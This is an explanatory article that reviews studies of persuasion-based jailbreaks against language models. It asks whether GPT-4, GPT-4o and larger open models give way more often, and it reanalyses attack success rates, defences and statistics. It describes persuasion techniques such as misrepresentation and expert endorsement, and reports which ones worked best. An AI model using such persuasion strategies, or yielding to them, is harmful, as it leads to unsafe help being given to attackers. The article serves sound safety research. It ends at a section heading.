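# Are more capable language models easier to persuade into unsafe answers?

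## What is a persuasion-based attack, and what would inverse scaling mean?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with violence or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. A persuasion-based attack reads like ordinary conversation, unlike many jailbreaks. Its writer, a person or another model, offers reasons, invokes an authority, appeals to emotion or applies social pressure.

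The claim that stronger models might be easier to persuade comes from an early study of these attacks, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024). It reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 was persuaded slightly more often than the weaker GPT-3.5, and suggested that better understanding makes a model more open to persuasion. Inverse scaling is any pattern in which a desired behaviour gets worse as models become larger or more capable. If resistance to persuasion follows this pattern, ordinary progress in AI makes one kind of misuse easier. Whether resistance does decline with capability depends a good deal on what one measures.

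### How a chat model comes to refuse

Development begins with pretraining. Over weeks or months, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections whenever its predictions are wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls the result a "base model", which is the standard term. A base model contains a great deal of information and can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them.

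Those habits come from post-training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it learns to respond as an assistant would. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the rest. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to refuse or to answer safely, and sometimes adds adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks. The model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, and safety training mainly changes when it uses it.

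Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI traditionally trained its models to either comply fully or refuse, in the simplest case with only a short apology, depending on what the user seemed to intend. To show the weakness of this approach, they gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, a technical question in two wordings that asked for exactly the same information. It fully answered the neutral wording and refused the blunter one. If a model decides by apparent intent, an attacker can try to get an unsafe answer by making their intent look harmless.

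For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to grading the answer. Each training response receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe answer can still get a high reward by giving general guidance or by declining and pointing to an alternative. Yuan and colleagues found that this made answers safer for requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and left safety about the same for openly malicious ones. In principle, it should also make persuasive excuses less effective, because an excuse doesn't change what the answer contains. But it makes refusals harder to count, because many replies now fall between full compliance and refusal.

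### Strings, role-play and argument

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, gives a compact formal definition. The attacker has a harmful request *P* that the target model *M* would normally refuse, so they apply a transformation *T* and send *T*(*P*) instead. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether the target's answer, *M*(*T*(*P*)), fulfils the malicious purpose of *P*. The judge compares the answer with the original request and never sees the rewritten one. This matters for persuasion because an answer can suit a long, polite rewrite and still contain nothing the attacker wanted.

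Jailbreaks differ in how they transform a request, and at one extreme a computer finds the change automatically. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced a method that adds a suffix to the user's request and searches for tokens (words or fragments of words) that make the model begin to comply. The aim is a single suffix that works with any request. The search needs access to a model's internals, but the suffixes it finds also work to some degree on models that the attacker can only query. The suffixes are gibberish to a human reader. The attack seems to work less well on larger models, according to *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which tests the best-known version of the method.

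Other attackers write readable but odd instructions, such as telling the model to play a character who has no rules or setting the request inside a novel. Zeng and colleagues argue that such prompts still treat the model as something that follows commands, while persuasion treats it as something one talks to. They drew on psychology, communication research and marketing to list 40 persuasion techniques under 13 broader strategies. In their harmless example of a "logical appeal", the request "Please quit smoking" becomes a short argument about disease and life expectancy. They call a harmful request rewritten with one of the 40 techniques a persuasive adversarial prompt, or PAP. The techniques include threats and misrepresentation, so a false claim to be a doctor counts as persuasion here.

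The line between persuasion-based attacks and other jailbreaks is not always clear. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven families by mechanism and put persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs) in the "strategy-based" family with role-play. Zeng and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of their own prompts overlapped with methods such as fictional scenes. The distinction is still useful because an average across jailbreaks can mix attacks that become less effective on larger models with attacks that may become more effective.

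### Attack success rate and the persuasion effect

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Zeng and colleagues used two different measures in the same paper. In one experiment they counted the share of attack prompts that worked, and in another the share of 50 harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked. In the second, they tried up to 40 techniques per trial and ran up to ten trials per request, so a request could count as a success after 399 failures. Chouldechova and colleagues liken mixing such figures to comparing a three-year survival rate under one treatment with a two-year rate under another. The number of attempts and the choice of judge can each change an ASR substantially.

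An ASR also doesn't measure how much the persuasion contributed, since some models would have answered the plain request. The persuasion effect is the compliance rate with persuasion minus the rate for the same request without it. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* using pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair used a principle of influence, and the other had similar length, tone and context but no such principle. Across 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models, compliance averaged 35.3% for the controls and 51.3% with persuasion, an effect of 16 percentage points.

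How strong a persuasion attack appears depends on what it is compared with. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested an old sales technique on nine current models: make a large request, let the model refuse it, then ask for something smaller. The natural baseline is to ask for the smaller thing directly. Jordan also tested a baseline that, like the technique, has an earlier turn, in this case a harmless question on the same topic. The harmless question lowered later compliance on all nine models, so measuring against this baseline would have made the technique look stronger than it was, by enough to change the verdict for five of them.

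### Inverse scaling and the contest to find it

By the early 2020s, researchers knew that language models get better at predicting text, in a regular way, as developers add parameters, data and computing power. But predicting what people write is different from doing what a user wants, and people write many things that are wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, larger models gave correct answers less often than smaller ones.

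McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to collect more such cases, and reported the results in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Entrants submitted a task with at least 300 examples, an argument for why it mattered, and plots showing how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organisers then tested the task on other model series from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, some of them private so that nobody could tailor an entry to them. "Scale" meant the amount of computation used in training, which varied by a factor of about 100,000. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded no second or grand prizes because no entrant made a strong enough case that the failure would have serious consequences in the real world.

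The winning tasks are easy for people, and McKenzie and colleagues trace the failures to four likely causes:

- **Strong memories.** Told to end a well-known saying with an unexpected word, larger models more often supplied the usual one.
- **Imitated mistakes.** Larger models got a simple deduction wrong in the way that people often do.
- **An easier task nearby.** Given multiple-choice questions with a "not" added, small models guessed, while larger ones answered confidently as if the "not" were absent.
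- **Misleading examples.** Shown several correctly labelled bets in which the wise choice always happened to win, larger models picked up the coincidence and began to judge bets by their outcome.

Prompt Injection, one of the winning entries in the contest, is close to a jailbreak. The model was told to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, and was then given a sentence that contained an instruction. The smallest models could not do the basic task. Performance improved with scale up to a point, then fell as larger models began to obey the planted instruction. McKenzie and colleagues think better instruction-following may be the cause, and the worst scores at large scale came from models with extra training to be helpful. This is much like the idea that persuasion attacks use an ability developers want. The parallel is limited, though, because most models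 in the contest had received no safety training, so an attacker had little refusal to overcome.

Most of the trends also failed to hold in larger models. The contest's tasks were public before the full write-up appeared, and Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all eleven on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times more training computation than any model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with scale on only four tasks. On six it followed a U shape, falling and then recovering, and on one it improved throughout. Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier distractor task. On this account, small models can do neither task and so score near chance, medium-sized models do the distractor and score worse, and very large models ignore the distractor and do the real task. They also point out that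 the largest model often did no better than the smallest, even where performance had recovered. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point about three of the six U-shaped tasks.

Inverse scaling trends can reverse. On the betting task, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. The original persuasion claim rests on a comparison of two models, which can show a difference between them but not how susceptibility to persuasion changes across a wider range of models.

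The idea of inverse scaling is also hard to apply to today's chat models. The contest mostly compared models within a series, where size and training computation varied and much else stayed the same. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. "More capable" can now mean larger, newer, higher-scoring on a benchmark or using more computation to answer. Two commercial models also differ in their safety training, so if the more capable one complies more often, the cause may be that training rather than its capability.

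### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that stronger models are easier to persuade could mean that they comply more often when an attacker uses persuasion. That is a claim about level, and it is inverse scaling in the plain sense. They could mean that persuasion adds more to a stronger model's compliance, which is a claim about the persuasion effect. Or they could mean that safety training improves more slowly than capability, a claim about pace. Any of these can be true while another is false. Invented numbers make it easier to see:

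| Invented model | ASR, plain request | ASR with persuasion | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, less capable | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| B, more capable | 5% | 35% | 30 points |

Model B is safer, because persuasive prompts succeed against it 35% of the time, compared with 50% for model A. But persuasion raises the attack success rate more for B. For this pair, the claim about level is false and the claim about the effect is true, so reporting either column alone would mislead.

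Part of the larger effect may simply reflect a lower starting rate. A model that already complies with 90% of plain requests can rise by only ten percentage points, so training a model to refuse plain requests also makes room for a larger persuasion effect. Which model seems more affected also depends on the unit. Suppose persuasion raised one model's compliance from 50% to 80% and another's from 10% to 30%. The first model's rate rose by more percentage points (30 against 20), but it grew 1.6-fold while the second's tripled. Effects in percentage points are easy to interpret if the starting rate is reported with them.

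Pairs like A and B exist. In tests by Jordan, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 complied 6.5% of the time when asked directly and 32.3% of the time after it had refused a larger request. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini went from 46.0% to 51.2%, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Opus 4.5 still complied less often than GPT-5 mini, but its rate rose about five times as much. The requests were mild, asking for a critical opinion of an institution, so the results are weak evidence about dangerous requests. They also don't support a simple link with capability, because the technique lowered compliance on several models, and the direction of its effect depended on model family, not scale.

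Before anyone looked for it in persuasion, researchers found in computer code that a model can perform better overall while a bad prompt has a larger effect on it. McKenzie and colleagues cite tests of Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, on prompts that contained subtle bugs. Larger versions wrote more correct code even from the buggy prompts, but the gap between their results on buggy and clean prompts was wider.

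The claim about pace is the hardest to test. Suppose B is the successor to A, and its safety training cut the ASR by five sixths for plain requests but by only three tenths under persuasion. We still can't tell whether safety training made less progress against persuasion than capability did, because a fall in ASR and a gain on a science benchmark have no common unit. One workable test keeps the attacks fixed and measures whether newer models resist them better. A stricter test lets the attacker use newer models as well, so a developer could pass the first test and fail this one.

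General statements about the field do not settle this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attacks have become more difficult, although users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps. That is a fall in vulnerability, which is compatible with either answer on pace. Xu and colleagues write that defensive efforts "lag far behind attacks", but their evidence is that researchers have published fewer and less varied defences than attacks, which reflects where researchers put their effort and not how much harder the next model will be to persuade.

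## What did the 2024 study find about GPT-4 and GPT-3.5?

Zeng and colleagues ran two experiments, and only the second included GPT-4. In the first, they tried tens of thousands of prompts on GPT-3.5 to see which persuasion techniques work on which kinds of harmful request. In the second, they used prompts that had succeeded to train a new model to write attacks, then tested its attacks on five models. The claim about stronger models is based on 50 requests from the second experiment.

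### Forty techniques, tried on GPT-3.5

Zeng and colleagues class 31 of the 40 techniques as ethical, including expert endorsement, compliments and storytelling. The other nine, such as threats, false promises and rumours, they class as unethical because of their effect on the person being persuaded. They counted 13 broader strategies in their January 2024 preprint, although their table lists 15, and corrected the number when they published the paper that August.

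To use the list at scale, the researchers needed a program that could apply any technique to any request. GPT-4 was unreliable at this. When asked to reword a question about self-harm, it wrote one about healthy ways to cope. So the researchers trained a version of GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting.

The first experiment covered 14 categories of misuse from OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 wrote three requests for each category, 42 in all. The attack writer then used each of 40 techniques to produce 20 versions of every request, for a total of 33,600 prompts (42 × 40 × 20). Three people checked a sample of 240 prompts and found that 223 (93%) used the intended technique correctly. GPT-4 scored each of GPT-3.5's answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

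GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests, but persuasion got some harmful answers in every category. Requests about fraud and other illegal activity succeeded most often, while those involving hate or violence succeeded less often. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, and threats were among the weaker ones. The best technique also depended on the category. Logical appeals worked well for unauthorised legal advice and less well for political campaigning, and the reverse was true of negative emotional appeals. The evidence for these differences is weak, because each pairing of a technique with a category used 60 prompts built from only three requests.

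This is decent evidence that persuasive rewriting works on GPT-3.5. It is weaker evidence that persuasion causes the effect, because a rewrite also makes the request longer, politer and often vaguer, and the 2024 study had no matched control prompts like those of Meincke and colleagues. The first experiment had only one target model, so it provides no evidence about whether capability matters.

### Five models, 50 requests

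For the second experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a new attack writer on 230 of the prompts that had worked on GPT-3.5, to imitate a person who learns from past successes. They tested it on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two Anthropic models that they call Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Llama-2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta. Their Claude 1 was Claude Instant, Anthropic's lighter and cheaper model. The 50 harmful requests came from a version of AdvBench, a widely used test set, with duplicates removed.

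The writer rewrote a request with one technique and sent it to the target. If the judge scored the answer below 5, the writer tried the next technique in a new conversation. Each trial used up to 40 techniques, so three trials allowed up to 120 attempts on each request.

The table gives the ASR as a share of the 50 requests, with the number of requests in brackets. It also includes two other attacks, over three rounds or trials, for comparison. In PAIR, a second model revises the prompt after each failure. GCG is the automated search for gibberish suffixes described earlier.

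| Target | PAP, 3 trials | PAP, 10 trials | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 68% (34) | 92% (46) | 30% (15) | 16% (8) |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% (43) | 94% (47) | 42% (21) | 86% (43) |
| GPT-4 | 88% (44) | 92% (46) | 54% (27) | 0% (0) |
| Claude 1 | 0% (0) | – | 4% (2) | 0% (0) |
| Claude 2 | 0% (0) | – | 4% (2) | 4% (2) |

Zeng and colleagues conclude from these results that stronger models may be more vulnerable to persuasion than weaker ones "if the model family is susceptible to persuasion". Persuasion succeeded more often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, both after one trial and after three. They suggest, but did not test, that more capable and helpful models can "better understand and respond to persuasion". They found the result unusual because earlier attacks had usually worked better on smaller models.

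This is a claim about level, in the sense used above. The results for the five models don't include success rates for the plain requests, so they can't show whether persuasion increased GPT-4's compliance more than GPT-3.5's.

### A lead of one request

Within three trials, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 44 of the 50 requests and GPT-3.5 to 43. Within ten trials, GPT-4 gave them to 46 and GPT-3.5 to 47. The models ran with default sampling settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt, so repeating the experiment might have changed which model gave more.

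A standard calculation shows how little a gap of one request can tell us. If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, the standard error of the three-trial difference is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 50 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 50) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the difference is 2 points, plus or minus about 13. GPT-4 could be 15 points more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 or 11 points less vulnerable, and these data would not rule out either. At ten trials, the difference is 2 points in the other direction, plus or minus 10.

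The samples were not independent, because both models faced the same 50 requests. A better test uses only the requests on which the two models differed, but it can't show a significant difference here, whichever requests those were. Persuasion succeeded on one more request with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, so the split among those requests must have been 1 to 0, 2 to 1, 3 to 2 or so on, up to 7 to 6. Each of these is as close to even as an odd number allows.

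The experiment also had little chance of showing that GPT-4 was easier to persuade, because the attacker had already succeeded on 43 of the 50 requests to GPT-3.5. The attacker would have had to succeed on at least 49 with GPT-4 for the first calculation to produce an interval that excluded zero. This is partly because the attacker made so many attempts at each request, which can make a large difference between models look small. If each prompt had a 2% chance of working on one model and a 4% chance on another, independently of the other prompts, then after 120 attempts the attacker would have succeeded on about 91% of requests to the first model and 99% to the second.

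This crowding near 100% also makes the reversal at ten trials weak evidence against the claim. The result after one trial should be the most informative of the three, and GPT-4 was ahead there. But with 50 requests per model and success rates in the middle of the range, a lead has to be nearly 20 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead after three trials isn't separate confirmation, since any request that succeeded in the first trial also counts as a success within three.

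The attack writer's training counts in favour of the claim that more capable models are easier to persuade. The writer learned from prompts that had worked on GPT-3.5, so we'd expect it to persuade GPT-3.5 more easily than other models, yet GPT-4 resisted no better. If the writer had been trained on neither model, or on both equally, GPT-4 might have been clearly more vulnerable.

The scoring, by contrast, may have made GPT-4 look easier to persuade than GPT-3.5. Only answers scored 5, the most harmful, counted as successes, and a more capable model can usually write a fuller answer. GPT-4 might therefore have scored 5 where GPT-3.5 scored 4, even if the two were equally willing to help. The judge could also make mistakes. In earlier work, its agreement with human annotators was good, at 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the procedure stopped at the first 5, so one mistaken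 5 in 120 attempts was enough to turn a failure into a success. The published rates don't show how large any of these effects were, or whether they cancelled out.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 seem to have differed in more than capability. The GCG suffixes (last column of the table) worked on 43 requests to GPT-3.5 and none to GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues think that OpenAI probably added protections to its more advanced models after the inventors of GCG published their method. If so, GPT-4 had protections that GPT-3.5 lacked, and comparing the two can't isolate the effect of capability. PAIR, whose prompts often use role-play, worked on six more requests to GPT-4 than to GPT-3.5. That lead (12 points, plus or minus 19) is bigger than the one for persuasion but still well within the range of chance.

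The gap between Llama-2 7B and GPT-3.5 is easier to distinguish from chance. After three trials it was 18 points, plus or minus 16. This fits the claim, since GPT-3.5, the more capable model, was persuaded more often. But the two models came from different companies with different safety training, and the attack writer had practised on GPT-3.5. By ten trials the gap had shrunk to one request.

### Did defences work less well on GPT-4?

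Zeng and colleagues also tested seven existing defences that work from outside the model, without retraining it. They reported that these defences were generally less effective on more advanced models and saw this as a second sign of the same trend, so it is important to check whether their data support the claim.

Two of the defences change the prompt before it reaches the target. Rephrase uses ChatGPT to reword it, and Retokenize breaks its words into smaller fragments. Rand-Drop deletes random pieces of the prompt 20 times and checks how the target's responses change. Rand-Insert, Rand-Swap and Rand-Patch make random changes to ten copies of the prompt and check the outputs for refusals. The part of RAIN tested in the study classifies the finished answer as harmful or harmless.

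This table gives the ASR that remained over ten trials, with the change in percentage points in brackets. The defences that did worst on GPT-4 relative to GPT-3.5 come first.

| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| RAIN | 70% (−24) | 88% (−4) | 60% (−32) |
| Retokenize | 62% (−32) | 76% (−16) | 24% (−68) |
| Rand-Swap | 76% (−18) | 80% (−12) | 92% (0) |
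| Rephrase | 58% (−36) | 60% (−32) | 34% (−58) |
| Rand-Patch | 86% (−8) | 84% (−8) | 92% (0) |
| Rand-Insert | 88% (−6) | 86% (−6) | 92% (0) |
| Rand-Drop | 84% (−10) | 80% (−12) | 82% (−10) |

Four of the seven defences reduced the attack success rate less on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. Two reduced it equally, and Rand-Drop reduced it slightly more on GPT-4. Most of the differences were one to three requests, but two were larger. Retokenize stopped 16 successful attacks on GPT-3.5 and eight on GPT-4, while RAIN stopped 12 on GPT-3.5 and two on GPT-4.

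Of the seven comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the persuasion experiments, the RAIN result shows the strongest contrast. If RAIN were equally good at catching harmful answers from both models, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 140 tries. But with seven comparisons, the chance that at least one would be this uneven by chance alone is about one in twenty. The difference may well be real, though I wouldn't call it established.

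RAIN also judges only the answer, not the persuasive prompt, after the target model has complied. A gap between the models at that stage could mean that GPT-4's harmful answers looked more innocent or that the check worked differently, but it would not show that GPT-4 was easier to persuade. Zeng and colleagues add that the check had no access to usage policies, context or a scoring guide, which may have limited how much it caught.

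The results for Retokenize fit the study's explanation better. The study suggests that altering the prompt is less useful with more advanced models because they grasp context better. After Retokenize, the ASR was 24% for Llama-2 7B, 62% for GPT-3.5 and 76% for GPT-4, as expected if more advanced models are better at recovering the meaning of broken text. But that ability would apply to any broken text, persuasive or not. The three defences that make random changes also did not follow the pattern. They did nothing for Llama-2 7B, the weakest of the three models, but helped the other two at least a little.

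Zeng and colleagues stress that even the best of the seven defences left an attack success rate of 60% on GPT-4, higher than the 54% that PAIR achieved with no defence. But the 60% figure allows ten trials and the 54% figure only three rounds, so the two are not directly comparable. Defences that they designed specifically against persuasion did much better.

The defence results suggest that defences that work by damaging the prompt may become less effective as models get better at understanding text. That could be true even if stronger models were no easier to persuade. The results come from the same 50 requests and the same attack as the main comparison, so they are not a second confirmation of it.

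### Claude and the missing condition

Neither Claude model gave a harmful answer to a persuasive prompt within three trials, and the attack remained weak against them over ten. The study therefore limits its claim about stronger models to families that are "susceptible to persuasion". It tested one Llama model, two Claude models and two GPT models. Only the GPT family had two susceptible models to compare, so the claim rests on a single pair.

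Zeng and colleagues suggest that Claude's resistance may have come from reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rates some of the answers that people would otherwise rate. This is a guess, because Anthropic's models differed from the others in many ways and the study did not compare two models that differed only in this kind of training.

In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues also tested Claude 1 and Claude 2 by combining 77 handwritten jailbreaks, which set up imaginary scenes, with the 50 requests. Of the 3,850 attempts on each model, 16 (0.4%) succeeded on Claude 1 and 376 (9.8%) on Claude 2. Two sets of reworded versions, with 11,550 attempts each, also succeeded far more often on Claude 2. The difference between the two Claude models was much larger than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and again the more capable model did worse. But these attacks did not use persuasion,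 and the two Claude models showed no measurable difference in their resistance to persuasion.

Zeng and colleagues drop this condition in their conclusion, where they write that more advanced models are more susceptible. Other researchers have repeated the broader claim. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested whether persuasive language could get models to give undeserved marks when grading answers. GPT-4o was more susceptible than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was more susceptible than the 8-billion-parameter version. To explain this, the paper cites the 2024 study as suggesting that stronger models understand persuasive content better and so are more influenced by it. The grading results may be sound, but a difference of one request in the 2024 study gives them little support.

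### What happened to the attack afterwards

Zeng and colleagues told OpenAI and Meta about their results before publishing them. In October 2024 they reported that the attack had become less effective over the following months, and released their data more openly as a result. They did not say by how much, or on which models. If developers can weaken an attack within months, the 2023 success rates depended at least partly on what safety training had covered by then.

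By late 2025, the same kind of prompt worked poorly against several much newer models. *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) tested five of the persuasion techniques separately. Prompts using misrepresentation, in which the attacker lies about who they are or why they are asking, fully succeeded 23.0% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19.8% on the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.2% on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and never on Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates aren't comparable with the 88% for GPT-4, which came from a test that allowed an attacker 120 attempts with 40 techniques. Developers also had nearly two years to prepare for a published attack, so the low rates don't show how these models would respond to persuasion that was new to them.

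## Do other tests of persuasion show stronger models giving way more?

In 2024 a second team, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, tested persuasion on the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with eight times as many requests. Their paper, *HarmBench*, set out to compare 18 attack methods across 33 models. Earlier papers had each used their own requests and scoring, so nobody could tell which attacks were strong or which models were weak. Persuasion was a small part of the project, but the results bear directly on the original claim.

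### The same two OpenAI models, tested again

The model that Zeng and colleagues had trained to write their attacks was not public, so Mazeika and colleagues prompted Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, to write the attacks instead. They used only the five techniques that had worked best in the original study. Each target model answered each prompt once, always choosing the most likely next token, so random sampling did not affect its answers.

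The attack success rate (ASR) is also calculated differently here, as the share of all persuasive prompts that worked. One success in five rewrites of a request counts as 20%, whereas the original test counted a request as a success if any of up to 120 attempts worked. That is why the rates here are far below the original 88% for GPT-4. They can be compared fairly with the rates for plain requests, because both are calculated per prompt.

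For most requests, the judge counted an answer as harmful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the result was poor. That removes much of the advantage that fuller answers may have given GPT-4 in the original study.

The 400 requests come in three kinds. Standard requests stand alone, contextual ones refer to supplied background text, and copyright ones ask for copyrighted text. Each pair of figures in the table gives GPT-3.5 first and GPT-4 second.

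| Model versions and requests | ASR, plain | ASR with persuasion | Persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, standard (200) | 16.5% / 10.0% | 10.8% / 10.8% | −5.7 / +0.8 |
| June 2023, contextual (100) | 43.0% / 52.0% | 28.1% / 29.9% | −14.9 / −22.1 |
| June 2023, copyright (100) | 9.0% / 12.0% | 12.0% / 15.8% | +3.0 / +3.8 |
| June 2023, all (400) | 21.3% / 21.0% | 15.4% / 16.8% | −5.9 / −4.2 |
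| November 2023, standard (200) | 35.0% / 7.0% | 12.3% / 11.1% | −22.7 / +4.1 |

On standard requests, persuasion succeeded equally often on the June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even if the five rewrites of each request always succeeded or failed together, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 6 percentage points each way, compared with 13 in the original test. So GPT-4 is unlikely to be much more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to this attack.

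GPT-4 scored slightly higher over all 400 requests, but about two-thirds of that lead comes from the copyright requests. For those, the judge checked whether the protected text appeared in the answer. A model that has memorized more text can fail this test more often even if it refuses no less, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that smaller models can't reproduce the text.

On standard requests, however, the effect of persuasion was 6.5 points more favourable to the attacker on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. The whole gap comes from requests made without persuasion, where GPT-4 complied with 20 of 200 and GPT-3.5 with 33. Persuasion removed GPT-4's advantage. The November versions show the same pattern on a larger scale.

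The June result calls for caution because a gap of 13 requests in 200 is about as large as chance alone could produce. The pattern also reverses on contextual requests, where rewriting reduced the attacker's success more on GPT-4. Over all the requests, the gap is less than 2 percentage points.

A bigger problem is that, averaged over all the models, only 13.9% of persuasive prompts worked on standard requests, compared with 23.9% of plain ones. Mixtral's rewrites may have softened the requests so much that the target models gave harmless answers, which the judge would then mark as failures. HarmBench is good evidence that GPT-4 was no easier to persuade with weak attempts, but it is much less informative about persuasion that works.

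### Large and small models from the same family

Models that one developer released as a family in several sizes make a better comparison than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mazeika and colleagues tested four attacks on six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no correlation between size and robustness within families. Robustness differed greatly between families. They conclude that training data and methods matter far more than size.

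Their persuasion results on standard requests for six open model families are below. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and the other figures are listed in the same order as the sizes.

| Family | Sizes | ASR, plain (%) | ASR with persuasion (%) | Persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | 0.0, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.7, 1.3, 0.8 | +0.7, +0.8, +0.8 |
| Qwen | 7, 14, 72 | 7.0, 9.5, 8.5 | 10.3, 9.2, 14.6 | +3.3, −0.3, +6.1 |
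| Baichuan 2 | 7, 13 | 14.0, 12.5 | 17.5, 19.2 | +3.5, +6.7 |
| Vicuna | 7, 13 | 21.5, 13.5 | 16.4, 16.1 | −5.1, +2.6 |
| Koala | 7, 13 | 49.5, 29.5 | 18.4, 15.9 | −31.1, −13.6 |
| Orca 2 | 7, 13 | 41.0, 44.0 | 16.3, 15.7 | −24.7, −28.3 |

Between the smallest and largest model, the success rate of persuasive prompts rose in three families and fell in three, and only Qwen changed by more than 3 points. But the persuasion effect was more favourable to the attacker on the largest model in five of the six families, although in Llama 2 the difference was a tenth of a point. In Vicuna and Koala, as with GPT-4, this is because the larger model refused more plain requests but did about as badly as the smaller one under persuasion. Five out of six is weak evidence, since six flips of a fair coin give five or more heads about one time in nine.

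The best support for the original claim comes from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024). Yi Zeng, who led the original study, was also a lead author of this one. The team wrote or collected 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, and reworded each one in 20 ways. Five of the rewordings use persuasion techniques from the list of 40. They tried the rewordings on eight models. To judge the answers, they trained a small model on human decisions about whether an answer really helped.

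This group includes two useful comparisons, one between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which Meta released together, and one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer, higher-scoring GPT-4o. The table shows the share of instructions each model fulfilled under four of the techniques, with the persuasion effect in brackets.

| Model | Plain | Logical appeal | Misrepresentation | Evidence | Expert endorsement |
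|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 60% (+38) | 51% (+29) | 45% (+23) | 49% (+27) |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 78% (+43) | 80% (+45) | 62% (+27) | 62% (+27) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 68% (+52) | 80% (+64) | 53% (+37) | 68% (+52) |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 90% (+60) | 95% (+65) | 82% (+52) | 90% (+60) |

Here the more capable model in each pair complied more often under every technique, and persuasion usually increased its compliance more. Averaged over the four techniques, Llama 3 70B complied about 19 points more often than the smaller Llama, and GPT-4o about 22 points more often than its less capable counterpart. With 440 instructions per condition, chance can't explain gaps that large. The average effect of persuasion was about 6 points bigger for the larger Llama and 8 points bigger for GPT-4o, but these differences are less certain.

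Those differences in effect are more striking than they look, because the stronger models already fulfilled more of the plain instructions. Llama 3 8B left 78% of them unfulfilled, and persuasion cut that share by a little over a third. Persuasion cut the unfulfilled share by more than half for Llama 3 70B, about 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 85% for GPT-4o.

Differences in training could also explain why the stronger models gave way more. Both also complied more with plain instructions, which suggests that their developers had trained them to refuse less. Llama 3 70B fulfilled 35% of the plain instructions, compared with 12% for Llama 2 70B. Xie and colleagues point out that GPT-4o answers most requests for advice on adult topics, which earlier GPT models mostly refused, and that this matches rules OpenAI published in May 2024. If a developer relaxes its rules for one model, that model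 becomes easier to persuade, whatever its size.

The judge may also have contributed. Xie and colleagues warn that a persuasive prompt can produce a list that looks helpful but doesn't meet the request. They included such cases in the judge's training, but more fluent models presumably write more convincing lists.

None of this explains why persuasion had such different effects in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Persuasive rewriting usually made attacks less successful in HarmBench, but in SORRY-Bench it raised compliance on nearly every model, often by more than 40 points. The most likely reason is that the rewrites differed in quality, although the requests and judges differed too. Differences between models may appear only when the persuasion is good enough to work.

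### Larger models that resisted better

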